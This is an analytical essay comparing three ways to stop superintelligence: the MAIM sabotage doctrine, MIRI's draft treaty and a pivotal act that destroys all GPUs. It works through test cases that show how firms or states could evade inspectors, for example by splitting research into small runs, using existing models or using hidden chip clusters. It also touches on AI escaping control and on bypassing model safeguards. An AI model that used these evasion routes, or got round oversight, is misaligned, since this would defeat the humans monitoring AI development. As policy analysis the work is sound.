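If a company melted the world's GPUs, it would destroy an enormous amount of other people's property, and governments would see this as an attack. The local police might arrest the team and seize its AI. Other countries could rebuild their chip factories and start a new race, with much less trust than before.

Critics of pivotal acts have asked how the company would prevent this. It would need to defeat the world's armed forces or win governments over. Either way, it would need an AI with many more abilities than melting chips requires, which undermines the hope of giving the AI a narrow task. One defender suggested very persuasive AI propaganda, or nanomachines that are almost impossible to remove. One critic answered that a company with such propaganda would effectively have become a world government, and that people would find ways around the nanomachines'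 definition of a GPU.

Yudkowsky said in one such discussion that he did not know how to solve the political problem, though he thought it easier than alignment. The most he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, forming a small secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore's government. Another participant doubted that Singapore could protect them, because larger countries would want the AI for themselves and a small state that had helped destroy their property would be under tremendous pressure to hand it over.

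Someone would also have to run the ban. Hospitals and power companies would ask for exemptions, and researchers would want to know how they could show that superintelligence had become safe. A treaty organisation would have procedures for handling these requests, however imperfect, but a company that had acted in secret would have to invent them while much of the world was trying to take its AI away. How long the act delayed superintelligence would depend partly on how well the company handled this.

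### When a government does it

A national government would be in a stronger position after a pivotal act, because it already has laws, police and an army. It might first seek a strategic monopoly by building superintelligence before its rivals, then use its lead to stop them from building their own.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a version of this strategy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarises his prediction that superintelligence would become America's most important national defence project. His chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well ahead of China and use their lead "to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

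Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had military technology that was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

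But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome these too, by finding hidden submarines, building much better missile defences, or sending swarms of tiny drones to sabotage the weapons. We can't tell from the comparison with Iraq whether this would work. A country would have to be very confident in it before relying on it, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

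Aschenbrenner proposes a deal with China rather than burning anyone's GPUs. Once it became clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous technology. He models this on the spread of civilian nuclear power, when countries received help with reactors in exchange for agreeing not to build bombs, and American military strength backed the arrangement.

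China would at least sign an agreement, whereas nobody would if a company carried out a pivotal act. But China would be agreeing because it had already lost. It also could not enforce the American side of the agreement, so the promise not to interfere would depend on the goodwill of every later American government.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty between equals "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating would not have changed much. If both had given up all their weapons, secretly building a few would have given either side an enormous advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble total disarmament, since being months ahead could be decisive.

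This is a serious argument against a treaty that takes effect when both countries are on the verge of superintelligence, but a weaker one against a treaty that stops them much earlier. Under the MIRI draft, a cheater would start from well below the danger level and would have to stay hidden for a long time, though that margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

In 2024, the US–China commission recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-like programme to race to AGI, which is the first half of this strategy. It did not recommend the second half, using AGI to shut down everyone else's projects. This omission would probably not reassure a rival much, since a government that won the race could decide afterwards how to use its lead.

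### Why would rivals wait?

Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the monopoly strategy because it assumes that rivals would sit still, when they expect China to sabotage the project.

Aschenbrenner sees the same danger. He writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", at least at the beginning, because each side will have only a short time to disable the other's data centres before falling hopelessly behind. He hopes a generous deal would discourage a last-minute attack. But he would offer it once an American victory was clear, and China's best chance to attack would come before then. An earlier offer might work better, although China would have less reason to accept it while it still thought it could win.

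The strategy also needs a big lead. Aschenbrenner would like about two years, so that the United States could pause for, say, six months during an intelligence explosion to make its AI safer and still be 18 months ahead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that the American lead was about six months in 2025. A six-month pause would have used up all of it, so the government would have had to choose between winning and being careful.

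Aschenbrenner believed that American companies would soon lose even that advantage unless they greatly improved their security, because China could steal their algorithms or their finished models. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that the security response he expected did not happen. American policy moved instead toward commercial deals and looser export controls. Dubach also notes that Aschenbrenner's plan for the government to take over the leading laboratories depends on AI staying controllable, and that research on deceptive AI has made this harder to assume.

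If the AI did not stay controllable, an American monopoly would not prevent the disaster that the other two proposals are meant to avoid, because the government would have built the dangerous system first. If it did stay controllable, the remaining danger would be the concentration of power in a few hands.

### How does MAIM differ from a pivotal act?

MAIM resembles a pivotal act because it involves one state disabling another's AI project without permission. The main difference is that a pivotal act would stop all the other projects and leave one actor with an AI that nobody could challenge. In MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, "capable nations" threaten projects they see as imminent threats to their survival. Each of those nations remains open to sabotage by the others, and ordinary AI development continues.

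A maiming attack and a pivotal act also need different tools. States could carry out a maiming attack with the spies, hackers and missiles they already have. Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act starts from the belief that existing tools are not enough and that someone would have to build the dangerous AI to use it against the others.

The difference could disappear if one state became much better at sabotage than the rest. Suppose the United States used advanced AI to disable every serious Chinese project while keeping its own projects safe from attack. It might call each operation self-defence under MAIM, but if it went on developing superintelligence, it would gain the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

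## Which routes to superintelligence does each approach leave open?

One of the three approaches may stop a project that another would not. The table compares the approaches on five of the six parts of a prohibition, leaving out the condition for lifting it. The pivotal act considered here is Yudkowsky's example of destroying all GPUs.

| Part | MAIM | MIRI draft | Destroying all GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
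| Forbidden act | A bid for AI dominance, above all an intelligence recursion | Building ASI, training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that leads towards ASI | Nothing by name, but large-scale training becomes impossible |
| Whom it binds | Any state or company that a rival state can sabotage | Members, though non-members also face the use of force | Everyone except, perhaps, the actor |
| Observable sign | None agreed; rivals rely mostly on spies | Chip clusters, FLOP totals and unapproved training methods | Whatever identifies a chip as a GPU |
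| Enforcer | Each rival state | Mainly the United States and China; any member may use force | The actor's AI |
| Sanction | Sabotage, up to missile strikes | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, trade sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Loss of the chips |

Six test cases show where the gaps are. A proposal's wording sometimes settles whether an act is legal. When it doesn't, the verdict is an inference, as are most claims about whether enforcement would work.

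### A state automates AI research in a known data centre

MAIM was designed for an intelligence recursion at a known site. Hendrycks and colleagues name such a recursion as a reason for sabotage, and rivals would know what to target. They would still have to learn that AI had taken over the research, because the building would look the same from a satellite whether people or AI were doing the work.

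Any rival could then act, though China or Russia would be more likely to do so than an American ally. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be right to worry, but it is hard to imagine Britain or Japan sabotaging an American data centre.

The MIRI draft also forbids this research, and its inspectors would already be on site. Article VIII restricts research by subject and makes no exception for research done by machines. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need the inspectors' written approval. But the state could keep each experiment below that size, and inspectors would then have to recognise thousands of small runs as a research programme.

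If the state were China or the United States, it could veto a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. The other country could still hack or bomb the data centre as a Protective Action. It might do the same under MAIM, but it would probably have much better evidence under the treaty.

A pivotal act, such as destroying the world's GPUs, prohibits nothing until somebody carries it out. After that, AI data centres would be useless, and nobody would need to know what their owners were planning.

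### A private firm automates a little more each month

MAIM permits everything short of full autonomy, which a firm could reach gradually. Suppose AI does half of a firm's research in January and takes over another three percentage points every month. It would do all of the research about 17 months later, and no month would look very different from the one before. During an assessment as long as METR's, which took 11 weeks, AI's share would rise by about eight points. MAIM's critics and defenders disagree about whether rivals could respond in time.

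The firm's own government might notice first, but MAIM would give it little reason to interfere with a company that was putting the country ahead of its rivals.

The treaty deals with this case better because it restricts research that greatly improves general-purpose AI, whether AI does 5% of the work or 95%. The draft allows American and Chinese auditors to work inside former AI laboratories, where they might see such research. Whenever the firm wanted to train a model above 10^22 FLOP, an unfamiliar method in its training code would also suggest to inspectors that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

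However, many of the draft's other checks, such as interviews with researchers, depend on people. As the firm automated its research, fewer employees would know what it was doing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers the likely automation of AI research alongside two facts that should help inspectors: few people can currently push the frontier forward, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. Automation would weaken the first advantage but not the second, so inspectors would have to rely more on watching chips and less on watching people.

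Destroying all GPUs would stop this firm along with everyone else. But a firm that is rapidly automating its research is among the most likely to build an AI capable of a pivotal act, so it might become the enforcer.

### A small team needs only a few chips

Sixteen H100s running for six months at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in that time, a team would need training methods about 400 times as efficient. That is roughly equivalent to three advances as large as the transformer, each reducing the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The laws of physics don't rule this out, though it would be a remarkable achievement for a small team.

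MAIM would probably not stop the team. Its supporters rely on separate controls on chips and models to stop small groups, and those controls do little when a group needs so few chips. Foreign spies would have no unusual building to find. If a government did learn of the project, it would more likely send the police, or call the government of the country where the team worked, than launch a missile.

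The treaty's text clearly forbids the research, because Article VIII covers methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for advanced general-purpose AI. The chips would be legal, but after about a week the training run would pass 10^22 FLOP and become illegal without approval.

If a team made such a discovery, people outside it might not know. The draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing discoveries that researchers make by accident. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work. Both measures would help with people who wanted to obey the rules or whom the authorities already knew about, but a determined team unknown to the authorities could ignore them.

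*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. As the compute needed for dangerous AI falls, more people have enough of it. The principle would then require inspectors to monitor any office with a couple of AI servers.

Destroying all GPUs would affect a team with 16 of them as well as a company with 100,000. But a method efficient enough to need only 16 GPUs might also work on ordinary processors. If the AI spared those, the team might only have to wait longer for its results.

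### A state outside any agreement builds in secret

MAIM applies even to states that have signed nothing. If rivals discover a state's project and consider it dangerous, they may attack. But the threat only discourages a state that expects to be discovered.

The MIRI draft also lets members use force against a state that never joined. Such a state could rent computing time in member countries, but inspectors would be monitoring the chips there, so a secret project would presumably avoid renting them.

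Inspectors would have no right to enter such a country, so members would have to depend on their intelligence agencies. The draft encourages but doesn't require members to help look for projects outside the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on keeping monitored resources from escaping than on finding capacity that was never under control.

Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. They don't know how long it would then take to get from today's best models to superintelligence.

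The danger grows if the secret builder keeps acquiring chips. At half their peak speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would take 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 40,000 would take 29 days. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses this problem for two rival countries that agree to pause. As compute grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which the other country stopped, so that country has less time to respond. The burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating may eventually outweigh what a country gains from the agreement.

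In Gan's worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Even 31.8 months is much shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. These figures are illustrative and assume that compute keeps growing. The MIRI draft would let the treaty's council cap chip production, which should let members sustain cooperation for longer. A non-member with its own chip factory could ignore the cap.

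Nanomachines that searched the whole world for GPUs would presumably find a secret data centre too. A less ambitious pivotal act, such as hacking every known AI company, might miss it.

### The United States and China build superintelligence together

A joint project would remove much of the reason for MAIM, because neither superpower would have to fear that the other was about to dominate it or want to sabotage a project it partly owned. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will one day run a slow, closely supervised recursion together, so their text permits a careful joint project.

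"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't explain who would stop a careless joint project by the United States and China. Russia and American allies might object, since they would share the danger if the AI escaped control, but attacking the project could mean a conflict with both superpowers at once. A joint project could therefore be quite reckless without anyone being willing to sabotage it. This is an inference from how MAIM works, since a threat of sabotage requires a capable state that objects.

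The MIRI draft forbids the project at first, because Article I bans ASI "by any means" and makes no exception for partners. But the United States and China are initially the only members of the Executive Council, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees, so the two countries could legalise their own project without another member's vote.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the treaty. It protects against pressure on one government, because the other can refuse the change, but not when both governments want it.

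Suppose the two founders began a joint project before changing the rules, and France became suspicious. France could request a challenge inspection, but both founders would have to approve it. It could legally take Protective Actions, but the founders would review the attack and could punish France for it. Adding other countries to the council as full members would help because each would have a veto. Both founders would have to agree to this, preferably before either considered a joint project.

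Scher and colleagues reject joint development for now because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and an international body wouldn't either. Their possible conditions for ending the ban include a strong record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution. The weakness is that the two governments with the most to gain from the project would decide whether it met those conditions.

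A third party could stop the joint project by destroying its GPUs, but only if that party had built a sufficiently powerful AI first. The partners seem more likely to build one first and use it to shut everyone else down.

### An old model does the research

A company could also leave its best model unchanged and set thousands of copies to work on AI research. It could start this work without a new training run, so the treaty's FLOP limits would not apply.

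*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that AI companies could continue to offer existing models to customers during a halt. Under the MIRI draft, it would be legal to use a model to help a bank with its software but illegal to use another copy, on an identical chip, to design a better training method. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether anyone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work.

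They note that many AI companies already monitor how their models are used, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons, though it is unclear how thoroughly. Inspectors could look for AI research similarly. But a request to speed up a program may look much the same whether the program handles bank payments or trains models, and a company could divide a forbidden project into many innocent-looking tasks. Thorough monitoring might require inspectors to read a lot of customers' private work.

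*The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous uses of existing models need a lot of compute, they may be possible only in large clusters that inspectors already monitor, which would make inspection easier. A hidden cluster of 16 chips could run some copies of a model, but not enough to form the huge research staff that a large data centre could run.

If the company found a better training method, it would need to train a new model to benefit fully from it, and inspectors might detect that training run. They would be less likely to notice an improvement that came from better prompts or from letting the model work longer on each problem. The draft does not count prompting as training. It does provide for tests of newly trained models, and Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for prompting methods that make old models much more capable.

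Under MAIM, the model's age makes no difference. Rivals may attack once the research is fully autonomous, but they would see little evidence of it. The company would not need a new building, and it might not even use more electricity if it diverted chips from paying customers. A sharp rise in prices might be one of the few public signs.

Destroying all GPUs would stop copies of an AI model from running at any useful scale. But engineers could keep the model's weights on ordinary disks and run it again as soon as they had new chips.

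### What do the verdicts depend on?

In the table, "text" marks a verdict that follows from the proposal's wording or, for the pivotal act, from Yudkowsky's description. "Inferred" marks a judgement about something the text leaves open.

| Case | MAIM | MIRI draft | Destroying all GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State automates research at a known site | Forbidden (text) | Forbidden (text) | Stopped (text) |
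| Firm automates gradually | Legal until fully autonomous (text) | Forbidden if it greatly advances general AI (text) | Stopped, unless the firm is the actor (inferred) |
| Small team with a few chips | Probably out of reach (inferred) | Research forbidden (text), but hard to detect (text) | Stopped on GPUs (text), perhaps not on other chips (inferred) |
| Secret project outside any agreement | Open to attack (text), if found | Open to attack (text), if found | Stopped if the AI finds the chips (inferred) |
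| US–China joint project | Legal if careful (text); probably unstoppable if careless (inferred) | Forbidden (text), until both agree to amend the treaty (text) | Stopped only if someone else acts first (inferred) |
| Old model does AI research | Forbidden once fully autonomous (text) | Model legal, research forbidden (text) | Stopped until new chips arrive (inferred) |

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that enforcement by force assumes outsiders can detect and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it there would prevent more capable AI. The small team breaks this assumption because outsiders can't detect it. A joint project might be completely public and still go ahead because nobody strong enough to interrupt it would choose to. If the only state that finds a project is the least frightened of those able to stop it, MAIM works only if that state is frightened enough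 to act.

The treaty can stop a project that every powerful government would tolerate, provided that its council doesn't change the rules. Its main weakness is that it works only if chips stay visible and the research ban holds. An old model in a large data centre might discover an extremely efficient training method while appearing to do ordinary work. Someone could then use that method to train a dangerous model on a small, hidden cluster, reaching superintelligence without a large training run at any stage.

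*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. If leaders stopped believing that the restrictions worked, they might abandon the treaty before anyone had built ASI. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves.

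### How much time would destroying the GPUs buy?

A pivotal act does not need a rival's objection or an inspector's evidence, but its effect lasts only until people can replace what it destroyed. If it destroyed chips but not the factories that make them, manufacturers could start making more at once. AI chips normally last only a few years, so the industry is used to replacing them, and the delay would probably be a few years at most.

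Destroying the factories and their suppliers would cause a longer delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Their estimate assumes a single country breaking an agreement while others try to stop it. But after a pivotal act, many angry governments might cooperate to rebuild, and they would still have the engineers who knew how.

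Research would not stop completely either. Tadepalli's formula gives a 15% yearly gain in training efficiency after a hundredfold cut in experiment compute. Even at that rate, developers could match an old model with about a quarter of the compute after ten years. Nanomachines that stayed behind to destroy every new GPU could make the delay much longer.

Even a permanent end to competition might buy less time than hoped. The forum post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that people who no longer fear outside rivals may still fear one another. In its main scenario, a limited AI protects a group of enhanced humans from all outside competition and lets them think for as long as they like. They plan to study their design for a much more powerful AI before launching it. Then the newest and cleverest members realise that their latest enhancement has changed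 their values. The rest of the group will vote to remove them from power if it finds out, so the newest members have a reason to push for an immediate launch.

The scenario is elaborate and, as the post notes, every extra detail makes it less likely. The post also gives a simpler example, in which a launch requires a two-thirds vote of the public. Most voters favour one design, but a minority with different values grows every year, so the majority may decide to launch while it still can. In an invented case where support starts at 70% and falls by one percentage point a year, the majority would have a little over three years to launch.

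A rushed launch would be dangerous even if the engineers could make the AI pursue exactly the goal they chose, because that goal might be bad. The post cites Parliamentarian CEV, a proposal to base an AI's goals on a negotiated version of what people would want on reflection. It was fairly prominent for years before anyone noticed that it would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

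A commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time should not count as pivotal. Another replied that Yudkowsky's broad definition includes giving researchers time to work on alignment, even though they might fail. Whatever the act is called, a company's directors could face the same pressure to act before a hostile shareholder vote, and so could a president near the end of a term. Requiring a larger majority for a launch might not help, because a majority that was losing support would then have even less time to act.

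## Which other dangers does each approach leave uncovered?

Hendrycks and colleagues list six AI threats to national security but rely on MAIM for only two of them, "superweapons" and losing control of an intelligence recursion. They propose other remedies for terrorism, AI agents that somebody sets loose, shifts in economic power and a slow erosion of human control. The MIRI draft and the pivotal act also focus on superintelligence, so weaker AI could still do serious harm under either.

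In 2025 Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures for their risk of four kinds of disaster. One is "lock-in", where the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
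| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt resembles the MIRI draft, and the threat of sabotage resembles MAIM. Light-touch regulation is roughly the present situation, where companies develop AI with little government interference. The table has no row for a pivotal act, but the closest match is the national project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere.

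Barnett and Scher describe the ratings as their own analysis, based mainly on the general description of each scenario. They did not calculate probabilities or survey experts. Both work for MIRI and openly favour a halt. The ratings are still useful as a list of claims to check, though some depend on assumptions that are not part of the actual proposals.

### Misuse by small groups

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a similar group make something far worse, such as an engineered virus. MAIM would not stop such a group, because the group would have no large AI project for a state to sabotage. People willing to die for a cause are also hard to deter.

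Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that AI will help defenders as much as attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. A new virus could spread long before anyone developed a cure. Power and water companies often leave software flaws unrepaired for years because they can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. In one of their examples, hackers make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the resulting surges burn out transformers that take years to replace.

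They therefore add separate measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that named the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, so the chip could switch itself off if someone smuggled it abroad.

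Chip controls do little against a group that only wants to use a finished model, because using one takes far fewer chips than training one. So Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to guard their models' weights, and governments to agree that nobody may publish the weights of an AI with the skills of an expert virologist. In their conclusion, they extend this restriction to models with advanced hacking abilities.

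The remaining measures apply to models that the public can use. Companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and verify customers' identities so that real virologists still get help. Governments would test these safeguards, and a developer would be presumed liable for part of the damage if someone used its AI to cause great harm.

Several imperfect safeguards can work well together. If each of three independent safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous requests, only one in 1,000 would get past them all. But most of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads the weights can avoid the filters and the identity check, and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

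A company could publish a model that is much better at hacking than its last one without breaking any of the three prohibitions. Suppose the company removes cyberattack material from the new model's training to limit misuse, and this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the previous model scored only 30%, the removal has cancelled just a sixth of the improvement. A model that understands software well can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. Once the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

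Under MAIM, publishing these weights would not provoke sabotage, because it is neither a bid for dominance nor a recursion. The nonproliferation measures might forbid it, but only if governments adopted them and decided that a score of 80% on such a test was too high.

The MIRI draft has no rule against publishing weights. If the treaty were already in force, its training cap would stop the company from building the model, provided that the training took more than 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty came after the release, people could keep using the model. They could also put much of the missing material back. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. If a model uses 50 billion weights at a time, a run that stays within the 10^22 FLOP approval limit could cover:

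10^22 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^10 tokens

That is 33 billion tokens, or a few hundred thousand books, probably far more than anyone would need to teach a model about hacking. The training would not break the treaty, although ordinary criminal law would still apply to any attack.

The treaty would help against misuse mainly by slowing the arrival of more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues expect that AI would be able to attack before defenders had finished protecting everything, even where full protection was eventually possible. A halt would give a water company years to repair its systems while the models available to attackers improved slowly. This supports the "low" rating for misuse, but less well if the halt starts after someone has published a very dangerous model.

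The same rating is harder to defend for the threat of sabotage. In Barnett and Scher's version, threats keep AI capabilities low everywhere. Under MAIM as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, companies can make their models much more capable as long as they avoid a recursion, so the risk of misuse depends almost entirely on the nonproliferation measures.

Destroying all GPUs would make large models very slow to run, for attackers and defenders alike. But a group that had already used AI to design a virus would no longer need the chips.

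### Concentration of power

MAIM, which protects states from one another, does not stop a government from using AI against its own people. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make an "unshakable totalitarian regime" possible. A government might use permitted models to read everyone's messages and replace the officials and soldiers who could refuse its orders. If it left other countries alone, they would have little reason to risk a conflict by sabotaging its data centres.

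A company could gain great power lawfully too. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if AI can do nearly every job, the owners of data centres could capture most of the economic gains. Governments could tax AI services and share the money, but a later government could stop the payments. They therefore suggest giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to others. Citizens could then withhold their computing power, as workers can now withhold their labour.

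The idea addresses a real weakness of cash payments, but the keys would protect citizens only if the government could not bypass them. The same government would probably issue the keys and license the chips. If chips needed regular permission to keep working, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose in order to stop smuggling, whoever gave that permission could also switch off an opponent's computers.

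The MIRI draft would create similar powers. Every 90 days, each country would have to update a register of its large chip clusters, including their locations and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. The draft also allows for controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not confirm that the chips' owners were obeying the rules. A government might falsely accuse a newspaper or opposition party of doing research the treaty forbids, as an excuse to seize its computers or question its staff.

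Under the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would monitor each other's countries, which might make it harder to hide an AI project. The inspectors would have much less reason to object to the other government mistreating its own citizens than to a hidden project. Because the treaty leaves existing models in use, it would not stop either government from using them for surveillance.

As with the research ban, Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries far more of this risk, because it could leave a few people in control of ASI. They add that many of the treaty's powers would extend existing ones, as the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities.

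Barnett and Scher add that a halt agreed by many countries, with the same obligations for each, is less likely to lead to authoritarian rule than one that the United States imposes after winning a race. But they rate the agreed halt's risk of lock-in as "mid" and its other risks as "low". They also list how to centralise computing power without enabling authoritarianism among the problems researchers still have to solve.

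The MIRI authors' reply is strong if ASI is close and its builders could control it. It is somewhat weaker if ASI is decades away, because governments would gain the new powers long before the treaty prevented anything. The reply also conflicts somewhat with the authors' main fear, which is that nobody could control ASI. If they are right, building ASI would not leave a few people in charge of the world, and the better argument for accepting the treaty's monitoring is that it might prevent human extinction.

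A pivotal act gives control to whoever performs it, even if that person never wanted to rule anyone. To maintain the ban, a company would have to keep an AI that nobody else could resist. Its directors would decide which hospitals could have chips and which governments to explain their decisions to, and no voter or court could remove them. If a national government acted instead, its own citizens might retain some influence through elections, but people in other countries would have none. This supports the "high" rating for lock-in under a US national project.

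### Gradual loss of control

People could lose control of AI without anyone building a superintelligence or breaking a rule. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen. A company first uses AI to write emails and handle paperwork. The AI does well, so managers let it run projects, then departments, then supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. Competitors have to do the same or lose business. Armed forces hand over more decisions because a slower army would lose. After some years people no longer have the skills to take the work back, and switching the AI off would do as much damage as switching off the power grid.

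Each decision might save time or money, so there may never be a point when anyone thinks it is worth stopping. A government could also keep the legal right to switch everything off while becoming less and less able to do so.

MAIM has no rule against this, and some of the paper's other recommendations might speed it up. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to adopt AI quickly in their economies and armed forces. They recognise the danger in military command, where an officer might approve the AI's suggestions by reflex. They want people to review the most serious or escalatory attacks, but not every small engagement.

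Their main remedies are legal duties and better forecasts. An AI would owe its user duties like those of a lawyer or financial adviser. It would have to put the user's interests first, keep the user reasonably informed and get consent for important decisions. Forecasting systems would help people see where a decision might lead. An AI that buys parts for a factory, for example, might have to warn the owner that its plan would leave the factory dependent on one supplier.

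These duties could prevent an AI from quietly working against its user. They are less useful when each user makes a sensible choice but the choices together leave society dependent on AI. The factory owner might understand the warning and still accept the plan because a competitor already had. Forecasts could help governments notice the pattern, but they would be less reliable if officials relied on AI to judge whether they were relying on it too much.

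The treaty would slow the process but not stop it. Businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models during the halt, and the draft does not limit how many decisions they hand over to AI. Barnett and Scher count slower disruption of society among the advantages of a halt, and more time would probably help schools, employers and lawmakers adapt. Their table does not settle the matter, because they define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with human interests, and people could become helplessly dependent on AI that had no such goals.

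Dependence would also make all three prohibitions harder to enforce. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors cannot tell whether people are using them for forbidden work. A government would be reluctant to order this if the chips ran its hospitals and banks. If they did, a maiming attack would also do more harm to civilians, and the victim would be more likely to retaliate.

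Destroying all GPUs would abruptly end the dependence on AI. If AI had already taken over food deliveries and electricity supply, many people could die before others relearned how to do the work. Waiting longer would increase the harm, but the actor might need that time to make the AI safe enough to use.

### War caused by enforcement

Enforcing any of these prohibitions could start a war. The risk is clearest under MAIM, where one nuclear power may attack another's property based on its own intelligence reports. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as "high" under the threat of sabotage.

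Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the race itself causes the danger. Governments have been tempted to attack rivals they expected to become much stronger. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Leaders who feared a rival's superintelligence would consider attacking even if no one had written about MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their work to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which analysed the nuclear threat without recommending that anyone carry it out.

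This is a fair defence of describing the danger, but the history can support a different conclusion. The United States did not attack China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, and the two countries have avoided nuclear war since. If leaders often feel tempted to attack but hold back, a doctrine that treats sabotage as the normal response might make them less restrained. MAIM compares much better with an uncontrolled race than with a treaty that would make most attacks unnecessary.

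Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a halt as "low". MIRI's draft treaty, which they both helped write, was published six months later and permits airstrikes as a last resort. A halt would carry little risk of war if everyone obeyed it, but it could be very dangerous if members had to enforce it against a nuclear power.

The total risk depends on both the number of attacks and how dangerous each one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MAIM led to five acts of sabotage, each with an independent 3% chance of causing a war. The chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. A treaty that led to only one attack would carry less risk, even if that attack had a 10% chance of causing a war. The treaty's inspections would therefore help keep the peace if they prevented most attacks, but one attack on a secret data centre in China might still be worse than several quiet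 cyberattacks under MAIM.

Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to be far from cities in case of an attack. Scher and colleagues decided against such a rule because many data centres are already near cities and could probably be shut down without much harm to people nearby. That may be true of cutting the power, but a missile could miss its target. A treaty that permits missile strikes would be safer if it also required large data centres to be far from cities.

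AI might reduce the number of mistaken attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code and commands, then report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model. A human inspector, by contrast, might remember or leak trade secrets. Both countries would first have to trust the AI inspector, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

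None of the three approaches would prevent a war that began for reasons other than AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade, which could cut the West off from most new AI chips. They want Western countries to build their own chip factories. This would make the West less vulnerable, but treaty inspectors would have to monitor more factories in more countries.

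A pivotal act would damage the property of every nuclear power at once. The actor would be safe from retaliation only if those countries could not strike back or did not know who was responsible, and if they did not know, they might blame one another. Even a limited failure could be disastrous, because a government whose data centres suddenly stopped working might think a rival had started a war.

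### How would each prohibition end?

The three approaches differ as much in how they might end as in what they forbid.

| Question | MIRI draft | MAIM | Destroying all GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should it last? | No fixed limit, perhaps decades | Long enough to arrange something safer, but not decades | Nobody has agreed |
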